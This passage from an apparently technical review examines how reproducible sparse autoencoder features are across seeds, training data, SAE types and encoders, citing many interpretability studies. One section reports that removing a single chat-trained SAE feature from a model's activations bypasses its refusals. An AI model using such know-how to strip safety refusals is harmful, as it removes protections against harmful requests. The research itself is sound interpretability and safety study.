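For nine runs, the true variance is 4B/9 + E/36. Treating the 36 pairs as independent gives (2B + E)/36 instead. If differences between runs dominate, so that E is close to zero, the true variance is eight times as large as this estimate, and the error bars should be about 2.8 times as wide. The 36 pairs then contain as much information as 4.5 independent pairs. If the variation is mostly specific to each pair, treating them as independent does little harm, but researchers need to check whether that is the case.

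One remedy is to leave out one run at a time, together with all its pairs, and see how much the average changes. The workshop paper also treats pairs as dependent. Adding more features does not solve the problem, because all the features in a dictionary come from the same training run, so an error bar based on 16,384 features can be tiny even if the experiment had only two seeds.

Gerasimov and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by comparing one reference SAE with 95 others, using each of the others only once. But the share of stable features describes that one reference SAE. Repeating the count with a few other references would show how much the share varies.

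### Networks that have learned nothing

Two SAEs could also agree because they both pick up patterns in the text that any network would pass on. Heap and colleagues studied this possibility for explanation scores. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several altered versions of each model:

- the model at its original random starting weights, before any training
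- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept (the vectors that represent each token at the input)
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the embedding each time a token occurred

They scored explanations of 100 features from each SAE with fuzzing, the test on highlighted tokens that Paulo and Belrose also used. For the largest model, scores for the trained network overlapped with those for the networks with random weights. The noise version scored near chance, so the test can produce low scores. The gap between trained and random networks was clearer in small models.

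The explanations for random networks may still be correct. A random network receives the same vector whenever the word "the" occurs, and some of that regularity survives random layers. A feature for "the" then correctly describes the activations, but it reflects the text rather than anything the network learned. To test this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks, as expected if features became more abstract, while features in random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

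The experiment concerns explanations rather than stability, but a second SAE could, for the same reason, rediscover a feature for "the". Above-chance similarity between two dictionaries therefore doesn't prove that the network learned their shared features. Gerasimov and colleagues used the matching control for stability, a random GPT-2, and found far fewer stable features in it than in the trained model.

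If a stability score drops on a random network, training contributed to the score on the trained network. This control does not show which features are stable because of training, since trained networks also have features for single tokens. The size of the drop also depends on how the weights are randomized. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, networks with random weights matched to the scale of the trained weights gave results closer to the trained network's than the original starting weights did. Comparing a trained network only with its starting weights could therefore exaggerate the effect of training. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained networks.

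### Dictionaries that have learned nothing

A complementary control keeps the trained network but prevents part of the SAE from learning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested three such SAEs. The first kept its random decoder directions fixed, so only the encoder could adapt. The second could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third kept a random encoder and learned the decoder and the activation thresholds.

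The following results are for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features, about 160 of which are active per token. Sparse probing here uses only the best feature for each concept. The causal editing test replaces some features of one word with those of another. For example, a successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken there.

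| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The SAE whose decoder stayed near its random start also scored 0.88 for explanations, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones on the standard tests is a little too strong. Across all models and SAE types, the fully trained SAE reconstructed activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons. It was also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, with only three seeds. The gaps are often small, though, and an SAE can clearly score well on these tests without much learning of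 directions.

One reason is that in a dictionary of 73,728 features, some will predict a given concept by luck. Another is that the encoder can learn to activate a random direction on a consistent set of inputs, which is enough for a good explanation.

Korznikov and colleagues also found that ordinary training can leave decoder directions close to where they started. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its decoder directions had barely moved. This may explain the near-chance agreement between decoders in the workshop paper. If two runs start from unrelated random directions and reduce the error mainly by adjusting them slightly, both can reconstruct well and still have unrelated dictionaries.

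A fully trained SAE that clearly beats these restricted versions has gained something from learning its directions or its encoder. If it only ties with them, the test may be too easy, so a tie does not prove that its features are meaningless. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of current evaluations, not as a verdict on SAEs.

A random decoder also shows why stability scores need independent starting points. Two SAEs with the same frozen random decoder would have a stability of exactly 1, even though neither had learned any directions. If the two decoders were drawn separately, their similarity would be about 0.09, the chance level for decoders of this size. Their sparse probing scores would probably still be close to those of a fully trained SAE, so comparing runs with independent starts can reveal a failure that sparse probing would miss.

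## Changing the amount and the source of the training data

Most of the experiments so far changed the seed and kept the training data fixed. But training an SAE also involves choosing how much text to run through the network, and what kind. Both choices affect how many examples of each feature the SAE gets. A feature that is active on one in a million tokens of web text has about 5 examples in 5 million tokens and 500 in 500 million, but it may have none in a collection of children's stories.

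### From 5 million to 500 million tokens

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how the amount of training data affects SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. They used four SAE types: ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK, which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes. They trained the SAEs on 1%, 5% or 10% of each model's activations on a stream of web text (5, 25 or 50 million tokens), with the full 500 million tokens as the reference. They kept the other settings the same, including the number of optimization steps.

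They also write that they used each activation only once, which conflicts with a fixed number of steps. At their batch size of 2,048, the reference takes about 244,000 steps, but 5 million activations would run out after about 2,400. The results suggest that they fixed the number of steps and reused the activations. The sparsity penalty grows to full strength over the first 5,000 steps, so a run of 2,400 steps would have ended at about half strength. For ReLU SAEs on Gemma with 16,384 features, the reference had 84 active features per token at the strongest penalty and 271 at half that penalty. The run on 5 million tokens had 83 at the strongest penalty, so it probably trained for the full number of steps and used each activation about 100 times.

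Reconstruction was nearly as good with a small fraction of the training data. Ghosh and colleagues replaced the language model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured the loss recovered, which is 1 if the model predicts text as well as before and 0 if it does no better than with the activations set to zero. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma with 16,384 features and 80 active per token, the loss recovered was 0.979 at 5 million training tokens, 0.985 at 50 million and 0.987 at 500 million. Many other benchmark scores did not improve steadily with more data, and feature absorption in the ReLU SAEs on Gemma got significantly worse.

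The features needed much more data. The table gives the share of features that matched one in the reference SAE under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

| Model | SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
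| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

Noise is one plausible reason for the low shares at 5 million tokens. A feature that is active on 100 of every million tokens has about 500 examples in 5 million, and its direction in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 components. A few hundred examples may be enough to find roughly the right direction but too few to reach a cosine similarity of 0.7.

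### The missing comparison

Ghosh and colleagues did not compare two 500-million-token runs with different seeds, so we don't know how high these shares could go and can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the seed. If two such BatchTopK runs on Gemma shared 30% of their features, the 29% at 50 million tokens would mean that the other 450 million made almost no difference. If they shared 90%, lack of data would explain most of the mismatch.

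The paper does not state which seeds the runs used, but its examples suggest that they all started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs of matched ReLU features, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). With at least 16,384 features, this would almost never happen by chance. Feature 2782 has an average similarity of less than 0.2 to its partner, so the shared number probably comes from the same starting weights rather than from the runs converging.

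Starting runs from the same initialization can raise agreement, as it did for the archetypal SAEs. A dead feature that never moves from its initial value would match perfectly across those runs. This may be one reason ReLU scored higher than BatchTopK here, since the BatchTopK training included an extra loss that revives dead features.

It also weakens Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that recognizable counterparts emerge before closely matching ones. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings already chose the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK features on Gemma, but two runs with the same starting weights could produce much of this agreement without learning the same thing. In one example pair of ReLU features with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

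### When more data should produce the same features

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when a random fraction of the data should lead to the same features as all of it. They measure the distance between two dictionaries as

d(D, D′) = min over P of ‖D − D′P‖

where P reorders the columns of D′. The distance is zero if both dictionaries contain the same directions. The theorem states that the distance approaches zero as the amount of data grows, for both decoder and encoder, under four conditions:

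1. Both runs have the same loss function, and their data come from the same distribution.
2. With enough data, the average loss on the sample approaches the expected loss on new data, for every possible SAE.
3. Training gets close to the lowest loss that is possible on its sample.
4. All SAEs with the lowest expected loss have the same features, up to order, and any SAE with clearly different features has a clearly higher loss.

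The proof is short. Let a be the largest gap between the sample loss and the expected loss, and let η be the amount by which training misses the lowest sample loss. The expected loss of the trained SAE is then at most 2a + η above the lowest possible value. By the fourth condition, every dictionary at a distance of ε or more from the best one has an expected loss at least Δ(ε) above the minimum, where Δ(ε) is greater than zero. Once

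2a + η < Δ(ε)

the trained dictionary must be within ε of the best one. The same holds for the other run, so the two are within 2ε of each other.

The fourth condition, identifiability, fails if two different dictionaries both give the lowest expected loss, as the two pairs of directions in the earlier plane example might. Δ(ε) is then zero when ε equals the distance between them, so more data and better training can reduce 2a + η to nearly zero without making the runs learn the same dictionary.

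The proof does not depend on the starting weights, so it also applies to two runs that differ only in their seed. Paulo and Belrose found 42% overlap after 8 billion tokens, and Gerasimov and colleagues found about 8% of features still unstable after 10 billion. The third or fourth condition therefore probably fails for SAEs like these, and more data alone is unlikely to make different runs learn the same dictionary. The theorem also does not establish how much data is enough, because it only covers what happens as the amount grows without limit.

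### Random or diverse activations?

A smaller training set might be more useful if its activations were more varied. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. On Gemma, farthest-point sampling raised the average length of the selected activations by 29% at 5 million tokens and 19% at 50 million, while random selection left it unchanged.

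Random selection gave better reconstruction than farthest-point sampling. For the BatchTopK SAE described above, the loss recovered at 5 million tokens was 0.979 with random selection and 0.951 with farthest-point sampling. But farthest-point sampling gave higher explanation scores in 79% of the comparisons across models, SAE types and budgets.

Some of that advantage may come from sparsity. At 50 million tokens, the same BatchTopK SAE had about 80 active features per token and an explanation score of 0.835 with random selection, compared with 58 features and a score of 0.853 with farthest-point sampling. Sparser SAEs tended to have higher explanation scores in this study, and with random selection alone, going from 160 active features to 80 raised the score from 0.778 to 0.835. A fair test would compare the two selection methods at the same measured sparsity.

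The researchers did not report whether diverse activations make features more reproducible. Farthest-point sampling changes the data distribution, which violates the first condition of their theorem, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the same features as in the reference.

### Text from another source

Changing the source of the text can affect the features more than changing the seed. The LessWrong post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares the effects of several changes to SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using nearest-neighbour matching of decoder directions. The standard SAE used TopK and had 12,288 features, with 16 active per token. All results except those in the first row are for SAEs trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

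| What differed between the SAEs | Features with a close match |
|---|---|
| Dataset | 6–29% |
| Seed | 55% |
| SAE type | 54–60% |
| Number of active features (16, 32 or 64) | 43–56% |
| Dictionary size, matching the smaller to the larger | 73–89% |
| Dictionary size, matching the larger to the smaller | 26–47% |

The lowest feature overlap, 6%, was between SAEs trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and RedPajama, a broad text collection. The highest, 29%, was between SAEs trained on RedPajama and the Pile, which is also broad. The SAEs in the dataset comparisons seem to have shared a seed, and if so, they learned mostly different features despite starting from the same initialization. Each figure comes from a single pair of SAEs on one small model, but the gap between 29% and 55% is large enough to take seriously.

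In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested whether the kind of training text affects how well two seeds agree when both runs use the same text. They suspected that SAEs become unstable when this text is unlike anything the language model learned from. To avoid this, they had each language model generate the text for its SAEs, starting from only a beginning-of-text marker. They trained TopK SAEs from two seeds, mostly on 100 million tokens, and counted one-to-one decoder matches with a similarity of at least 0.7. For two Pythia models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, they compared the generated text with three collections of instructions and answers.

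| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Alpaca | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

A model's own generated text gave the most overlap on both models, but on Pythia 1.4B it beat Alpaca by only about 10 features out of 14,336. With one pair of seeds per setting, a gap that small is not evidence of a real difference. Text generated by the other Pythia model also gave less overlap than a model's own text, which fits the paper's explanation.

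Ordinary web text fit that model less well. On five other models, SAEs trained on web text shared more features across seeds than SAEs trained on generated text in all five cases for the Pile and in four for FineWeb, another web collection. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what the models have learned, while their generated text began with too narrow a range of words. The variety of the training text may therefore matter as much as its familiarity.

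Overlap differed much more between models than between texts. It was 9–11% for Llama 3.1 8B and 52–54% for GPT-2. The three models with the lowest learning rates also had the lowest overlap, so some of these SAEs may have needed longer training. More overlap did not always mean a better SAE. The SAEs trained on generated text did better than those trained on web text in 12 of 18 tests of how well their features predict properties such as sentiment or topic.

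### Chat and medical text

An early study showed how much the source of the training data can matter for safety research. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two ReLU SAEs on a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. One used 400 million tokens from the Pile, and the other used 400 million from chatbot conversations. The researchers tested both SAEs on the refusal direction, the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction makes the model refuse less.

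A single feature from the chat SAE approximated the refusal direction better than 32 features from the Pile SAE combined. Removing that feature's direction from the model's activations bypassed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself. The gap between the two SAEs would have been hard to predict from explained variance, the usual measure of quality, which on chat text was 75% for the Pile SAE and 81% for the chat SAE.

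The training text even mattered more than the model version. An SAE trained on chat text with the base model captured the refusal direction better than one trained on the Pile with the chat model. But Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE on each dataset and note that they did not vary the seed. A second Pile SAE might have found a better refusal feature, although it would be surprising if the seed alone explained a gap of one feature against more than 32.

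In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. On Gemma 2 models, these explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size. O'Neill and colleagues argue that a dictionary of fixed size uses most of its features on common patterns when trained on broad text, so restricting the text leaves room for rarer medical concepts.

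A specialist dictionary may still depend on the particular collection it was trained on. To check this, *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trains SAEs and explains their features on one medical collection, then tests the SAEs and the explanations on five others. This measures whether one dictionary remains useful on new text, not whether retraining on that text would give the same features.

### Absent or learned differently?

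A feature can be missing from a second dictionary because the new text never activates it, or because the second SAE learned to represent the same information differently. Only the latter is evidence that the feature is unstable, but both lower a matching score.

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, give examples of features that a general dictionary lacks. They first trained an SAE on educational web pages, using activations from Qwen 2.5 7B. They then froze it and trained a small second SAE on specialist text to predict what the first one had missed:

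e = x − x̂

The second SAE had 1,024 features, about five of them active per token, and its output was added to the first reconstruction.

| Text | Explained variance, general SAE | With the second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 |
| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 0.774 |

On ordinary web text, the additions changed the explained variance by less than 1%, so the new features were mostly inactive there. One new feature responded to oxygen in chemical contexts, while the three closest features in the general SAE responded to numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. The low similarity between new and existing features is partly due to the method, because the second SAE learns only from what the first failed to reconstruct. The large gains from about five extra active features are better evidence that the general SAE was missing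 features.

Retraining can also remove features. When Koriagin and colleagues continued training the whole general SAE on United Nations debates, its explained variance rose to 0.850 on the debates but fell from 0.719 to 0.515 on general text.

The refusal feature is closer to an example of SAEs learning a concept differently from different data. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are rare in the Pile but harmful subjects are common. Their SAE trained on the Pile had a broader feature that responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", while the feature in their SAE trained on chat data responded at the end of harmful requests.

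Researchers could distinguish these cases by running the first SAE on the second SAE's training text. If a feature is almost never active there, its absence from the second dictionary is expected. If it is often active, they could check the second SAE's reconstruction error on those tokens, as Leask and colleagues did for the "make sure" feature, to see whether the information is really missing. They should also read some of the examples that activate the feature, because the first SAE's encoder may respond to the wrong things on unfamiliar text.

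### Separating the seed from the data

To separate the effect of the seed from that of the dataset, researchers need to train an SAE with every combination of at least two seeds and two datasets. With two of each, that takes four SAEs of the same type and size, trained for equally long on equal amounts of data. Of their six pairs, two differ only in seed, two only in dataset, and two in both. Rerunning one SAE with the same seed and dataset adds a pair that differs in neither.

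| | Same data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Same seed | A rerun, to check that the code gives the same result | Two pairs |
| Different seed | Two pairs | Two pairs |

Here the seed means the starting weights. Let S(seed) be the average overlap of pairs that differ only in their seed, S(data) that of pairs that differ only in their data, and S(both) that of pairs that differ in both. Then

loss from changing the data = S(seed) − S(both)

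gain from a shared start = S(data) − S(both)

For example, if S(seed) is 60%, S(data) is 45% and S(both) is 40%, changing the data lowers the score by 20 percentage points (from 60% to 40%), and a shared start raises it by 5 (from 40% to 45%). The rerun would be a poor baseline for either effect because it repeats every arbitrary choice and should score nearly 100%. Even a trivial change, such as reordering the text, could then appear to cause a large drop.

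None of these studies reports all three groups. The LessWrong post gives 55% for pairs with different seeds and 6–29% for pairs that seem to differ only in their data. Ghosh and colleagues' pairs probably also share a seed. Cho and colleagues report only pairs with different seeds, but they used the same two seeds for every dataset and released the SAEs, so anyone could compute the missing groups for GPT-2, Gemma and the Llama models without training new SAEs.

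The two datasets can be separate samples from one source, as in the split-half tests on EEG, or they can come from different sources. Testing both cases would show how much of the loss in overlap comes from the kind of text and how much from ordinary sampling. When the sources differ, researchers should also report the overlap among features that are active on both kinds of text. Otherwise, a feature for Russian text would count as unstable if it had no counterpart in a dictionary trained on English.

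Two seeds per dataset are a bare minimum, because one bad run would affect half of the six pairs of SAEs. Using five seeds on each of two datasets would require ten SAEs and give 20 pairs that differ only in seed, 5 that differ only in data and 20 that differ in both.

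## When dictionaries agree but codes do not

Most of the stability scores so far compare decoder directions. But the encoder determines when each feature is active, and two runs with the same directions can activate them on different inputs. Anyone who monitors a feature in a running model relies on its activations (its code), so they need to know whether another run would have activated the same feature on the same input.

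### One point with two codes

Suppose two runs both learn the directions east, north and north-east in a plane, and each input may use two features. The point two steps east and one step north then has two codes:

2 × east + 1 × north

1 × east + 1.41 × north-east

Both codes are exact and use two features, so they are equally good by reconstruction error and under TopK's limit. (An L1 penalty would be lower for the second, because its coefficients add up to 2.41 instead of 3.) The encoder from one run may therefore produce the first code and the encoder from the other run the second. The two dictionaries have a PW-MCC of 1, but the north feature is then active in only one run.

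To detect such cases, Nelson and colleagues match the features of two runs by direction and then compare the codes on the same inputs. They calculate overlap by dividing the number of matched features that are active in both runs by the number active in at least one. In the example, the overlap is 1/3. They also measure how far apart the coefficients are, relative to the average length of a code.

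They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent runs on unlimited data satisfy

‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D

for almost every input x. Here f and f′ are the encoders, D and D′ are the dictionaries, and Π reorders the features and may flip their signs. The definition does not say how small ε_z and ε_D must be, so it means little without numbers.

Their impossibility theorem shows that the codes can differ even when the dictionaries are identical. The proof constructs a dictionary with this problem.

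1. Take k perpendicular directions, where k is the number of features an input may use. Add two more directions in the plane of the last two, and place any remaining features somewhere in the same k-dimensional space.
2. The last two perpendicular directions span their plane, and so do the two added ones. Either pair, together with the other k − 2 perpendicular directions, can therefore describe every possible reconstruction.
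3. Take any encoder and rewrite its reconstructions using one of the two pairs. At least one of the two rewritten codes uses different features from the original, although the reconstruction is exactly the same.

The theorem settles the general question, but its dictionary is artificial. With k = 64 on GPT-2, all 16,384 features would have to lie in 64 of the 768 dimensions. Some of the rewritten codes also need negative coefficients, which most SAEs do not allow. The theorem therefore doesn't show how ambiguous the codes of a trained SAE are.

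### The restricted isometry property

A dictionary avoids this ambiguity if the features that an input might use are nearly at right angles to each other. The restricted isometry property expresses this as

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with a limited number of active features. It means that a code and its reconstruction have roughly the same length, and a smaller δ makes the match closer.

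To see why this makes codes agree, suppose two codes z and z′ with k active features each reproduce the same activation with an error of at most ε. Their reconstructions are then at most 2ε apart. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k active features, so if the property holds for codes of that size with δ below 1,

‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ)

With perfect reconstruction, the two codes must be identical. The spark condition also guarantees this, but it does not limit how far apart the codes can be when there is some error. In the example, the difference between the two codes has length 2 but reconstructs to zero, so no δ below 1 works.

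Nobody can check the property on every set of 2k features in a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for sets that occur in the data, formed by combining the active features of two inputs. They estimate how well a dictionary meets this weaker condition with a score that, for directions of length 1, equals

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ cos²(dᵢ, dⱼ) (i and j different features in S)

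where S contains the 2k features that the encoder rates highest for an input. The three directions in the example score 0.67, while 80 random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.10. Because R is an average, it can hide a serious problem. A single pair with a cosine of 0.99 among 80 features adds only about 0.02 to the score, but the encoder could easily swap one for the other.

Nelson and colleagues then prove that the dictionaries and codes of two SAEs nearly agree if four conditions hold:

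- The restricted isometry property holds for the observed sets, with δ below 1.
- For every feature, there are two observed sets that share only that feature, and no two features always occur together.
- The coefficients vary enough within each set.
- The reconstruction error stays below a small limit on every input.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. For k = 40, their formula limits the error to less than 1% of the length of the longest activation, even in the best case. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had an average squared error of 0.166 on activations of length 1, which corresponds to an error of about 40% of the length. The theorem helps explain what could make codes agree, but it doesn't guarantee agreement for SAEs like these.

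After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues worked with GPT-6 Astra to formalize the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and found that their assumption about varied coefficients was too weak. The proof needed varied inputs that share their active features in both SAEs, but the assumption guaranteed such inputs for only one. They strengthened the assumption and repaired the proof. The main argument is now checked in Lean, but the step that derives those inputs from the new assumption has only a written proof.

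### The identifiable SAE

Nelson and colleagues make three changes to a TopK SAE.

- AbsTopK, an activation function from earlier work, keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. One feature can then do the work of two opposite ones.
- A penalty on R discourages features that are likely to be active together from pointing in similar directions. They call an SAE with these first two changes an identifiable SAE, or iSAE.
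- A second version, iSAE-ME, also replaces the one-pass encoder with one that revises its code five times.

The example shows why revising the code might help. Suppose a one-pass encoder scores each feature by how far the point extends in its direction. North-east gets 2.12, east gets 2 and north gets 1. With k = 2, the encoder keeps north-east and east and uses their scores as coefficients. The correct coefficients are 1.41 and 1, but the encoder counts the overlap between the two directions twice. An encoder that receives its previous code as input can correct for this.

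On synthetic data with 4,096 true features, the encoder was clearly the problem. Two AbsTopK SAEs had a dictionary agreement of 0.935, but the overlap between their active features was only 0.49. Nelson and colleagues then kept the dictionaries and computed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one feature at a time and refits all the coefficients each time. The overlap rose to 0.91. With the five-step encoder, it reached 0.997 without a separate solver. TopK did much worse in this test, but the comparison is unfair because the true coefficients could be negative.

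The results on real activations are mixed. Each SAE had 4,096 features, with 40 active per input, and the runs used different seeds for both the starting weights and training.

| SAE | Pythia-160M: squared error | Dictionary agreement | Code overlap | DINOv2: squared error | Dictionary agreement | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
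| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK runs on Pythia shared about 23 of their 40 active features on a typical input. AbsTopK raised this to about 31. Adding the penalty on R reduced R on Pythia from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the level of random directions, but it also lowered the overlap. On DINOv2, the penalty raised the overlap. iSAE-ME reconstructed best but had the lowest agreement on both models.

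No variant beat TopK on both reconstruction and agreement, so the abstract's claim of both lower error and better stability holds only on the synthetic data. Orthogonal matching pursuit also gave less consistent codes than the trained encoders here, the reverse of the synthetic result. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimization causes most of the remaining disagreement, but say the SAEs may also be too small.

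### Solving for each code

*Beyond SAEs* removes the encoder. Its method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), calculates each activation's code separately, both during and after training. The researchers suspected that bad codes also make dictionaries inconsistent, because training adjusts each direction according to the inputs on which its feature is active.

1. With the dictionary D and offset d fixed, find the code z with no negative coefficients that minimizes

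 ½‖x − Dz − d‖² + λ · (sum of the coefficients)

An algorithm called FISTA computes the code in 30 rounds. Each round moves the code towards a better reconstruction, subtracts a small amount from every coefficient and sets negative ones to zero. The method then keeps the features active in this code and adjusts their coefficients again without the λ penalty. For example, if an activation is exactly 2 times one feature and λ is 0.5, FISTA gives a coefficient of 1.5 and the adjustment brings it back to 2. Next, for each active feature, the method finds the most similar feature active on the same input and adds a penalty if their cosine exceeds a set margin. Finally, with the codes fixed, it updates D and d to reduce the reconstruction error and the similarity penalty, then rescales every direction to length 1.

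The researchers first checked how much accuracy one-pass encoders lose. They kept the dictionaries of trained ReLU and TopK SAEs fixed and calculated new codes with FISTA. On synthetic data with 3,072 true features, the average correlation between learned and true coefficients rose from 0.83 to 0.98 for ReLU and from 0.86 to 0.95 for TopK. With 12,288 true features, the TopK dictionary was so poor that recalculating the codes did not help, and the correlation stayed at 0.02.

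The 16 synthetic settings varied the number of true features from 3,072 to 12,288 and made some features much more common than others. ConSDL recovered the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all of them. In the most uneven setting with 6,144 features, its directions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones, compared with 0.55 for TopK. However, it used 106 features per input in that setting, and the data had only about 60.

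The researchers took real activations from two vision models and two small language models, and tested three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels for each. They trained three runs per setting, with seeds that changed both the starting weights and the data order. Code agreement in the table is the average correlation between the coefficients of matched features. The last column gives the share of features that are neither dead nor near-copies of other features.

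| Method | Dictionary agreement | Code agreement | Usable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| MP-SAE | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| iSAE | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| ReLU | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| TopK | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| BatchTopK | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Matryoshka | 0.53 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

ConSDL beat the average of the six SAEs by 17.6% in dictionary agreement and 35.9% in code agreement. Weak SAEs such as Matryoshka inflate these gains. Against the best SAE on each measure, the average gains were 1.9% for dictionaries and 13.3% for codes, so ConSDL mainly improves code agreement.

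MP-SAE is the clearest case where dictionaries agree but codes do not. Its encoder is also iterative, adding one feature at a time, so iteration alone does not make codes reproducible.

The low code agreement of iSAE is harder to interpret. Its features have arbitrary signs, which Nelson and colleagues align before comparing codes. The definition of code agreement in *Beyond SAEs* includes no such step, so a matched pair with opposite signs would lower the score. In a separate comparison on the vision model CLIP, the order of iSAE and TopK was reversed, with iSAE scoring 0.59 and TopK 0.50. ConSDL came first in both comparisons.

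The usable share matters because near-copies can inflate dictionary agreement when two runs repeat the same few features many times. Without the similarity penalty, ConSDL scored 0.85 instead of 0.78 for dictionary agreement on CLIP, but thousands of its 12,288 features were near-copies. Removing these with a strict threshold lowered the score to 0.78, the same as with the penalty.

For the largest dictionaries on Pythia-160M, ConSDL took about 10 times as long per token to train as TopK and about 22 times as long to calculate codes afterwards, not counting the time spent running the language model. All four models have only 768 dimensions, so nobody knows whether the gains carry over to models with billions of parameters. The method also assumes that activations are sums of a few directions, and might do worse with concepts represented along a curve, such as the days of the week.

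### Does agreement between runs imply recovery?

In the synthetic tests of *Beyond SAEs*, agreement across runs correlated with recovery of the ground truth at 0.99 for codes and 0.90 for dictionaries. The researchers caution that agreement still does not prove recovery.

The correlation may not be as high on real activations. It pools easy and hard settings, and an easy setting raises both agreement and recovery for every method. So the overall correlation can be high even if agreement is a poor guide to which of two methods is better in a particular setting.

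Some of the synthetic results already break the pattern. MP-SAE had the following scores in the two most uneven settings for each of the smaller dictionary sizes.

| True features | Unevenness | Dictionary agreement | Dictionary recovery | Code agreement | Code recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 3,072 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 6,144 | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
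| 6,144 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The runs agreed on dictionary directions that were mostly wrong. Code agreement was almost zero in the same runs, so it would have revealed the failure. This is a good reason to report both dictionary and code agreement.

The synthetic data also leave out a likely cause of shared errors, because each true feature is active independently of the others, whereas real concepts often occur together. Feature absorption depends on this co-occurrence. If absorption affects every run in the same way, both dictionaries and codes can agree across runs and still be wrong. Synthetic data in which some features imply others would provide a better test.

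### Constraining the weights

Two cheaper methods keep the one-pass encoder and restrict its weights. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, require every feature's encoder row Eᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ to satisfy

Eᵢ · dᵢ = 1

They train a free vector aᵢ in place of the encoder row and calculate the row from it:

Eᵢ = aᵢ + ((1 − aᵢ · dᵢ) / ‖dᵢ‖²) dᵢ

If an activation is 3 times dᵢ and the offsets are zero, the encoder now gives feature i a coefficient of 3. The part of Eᵢ at right angles to dᵢ is still unconstrained, and it determines how the feature responds to the directions of other features. Two runs with the same dictionary can therefore produce different codes.

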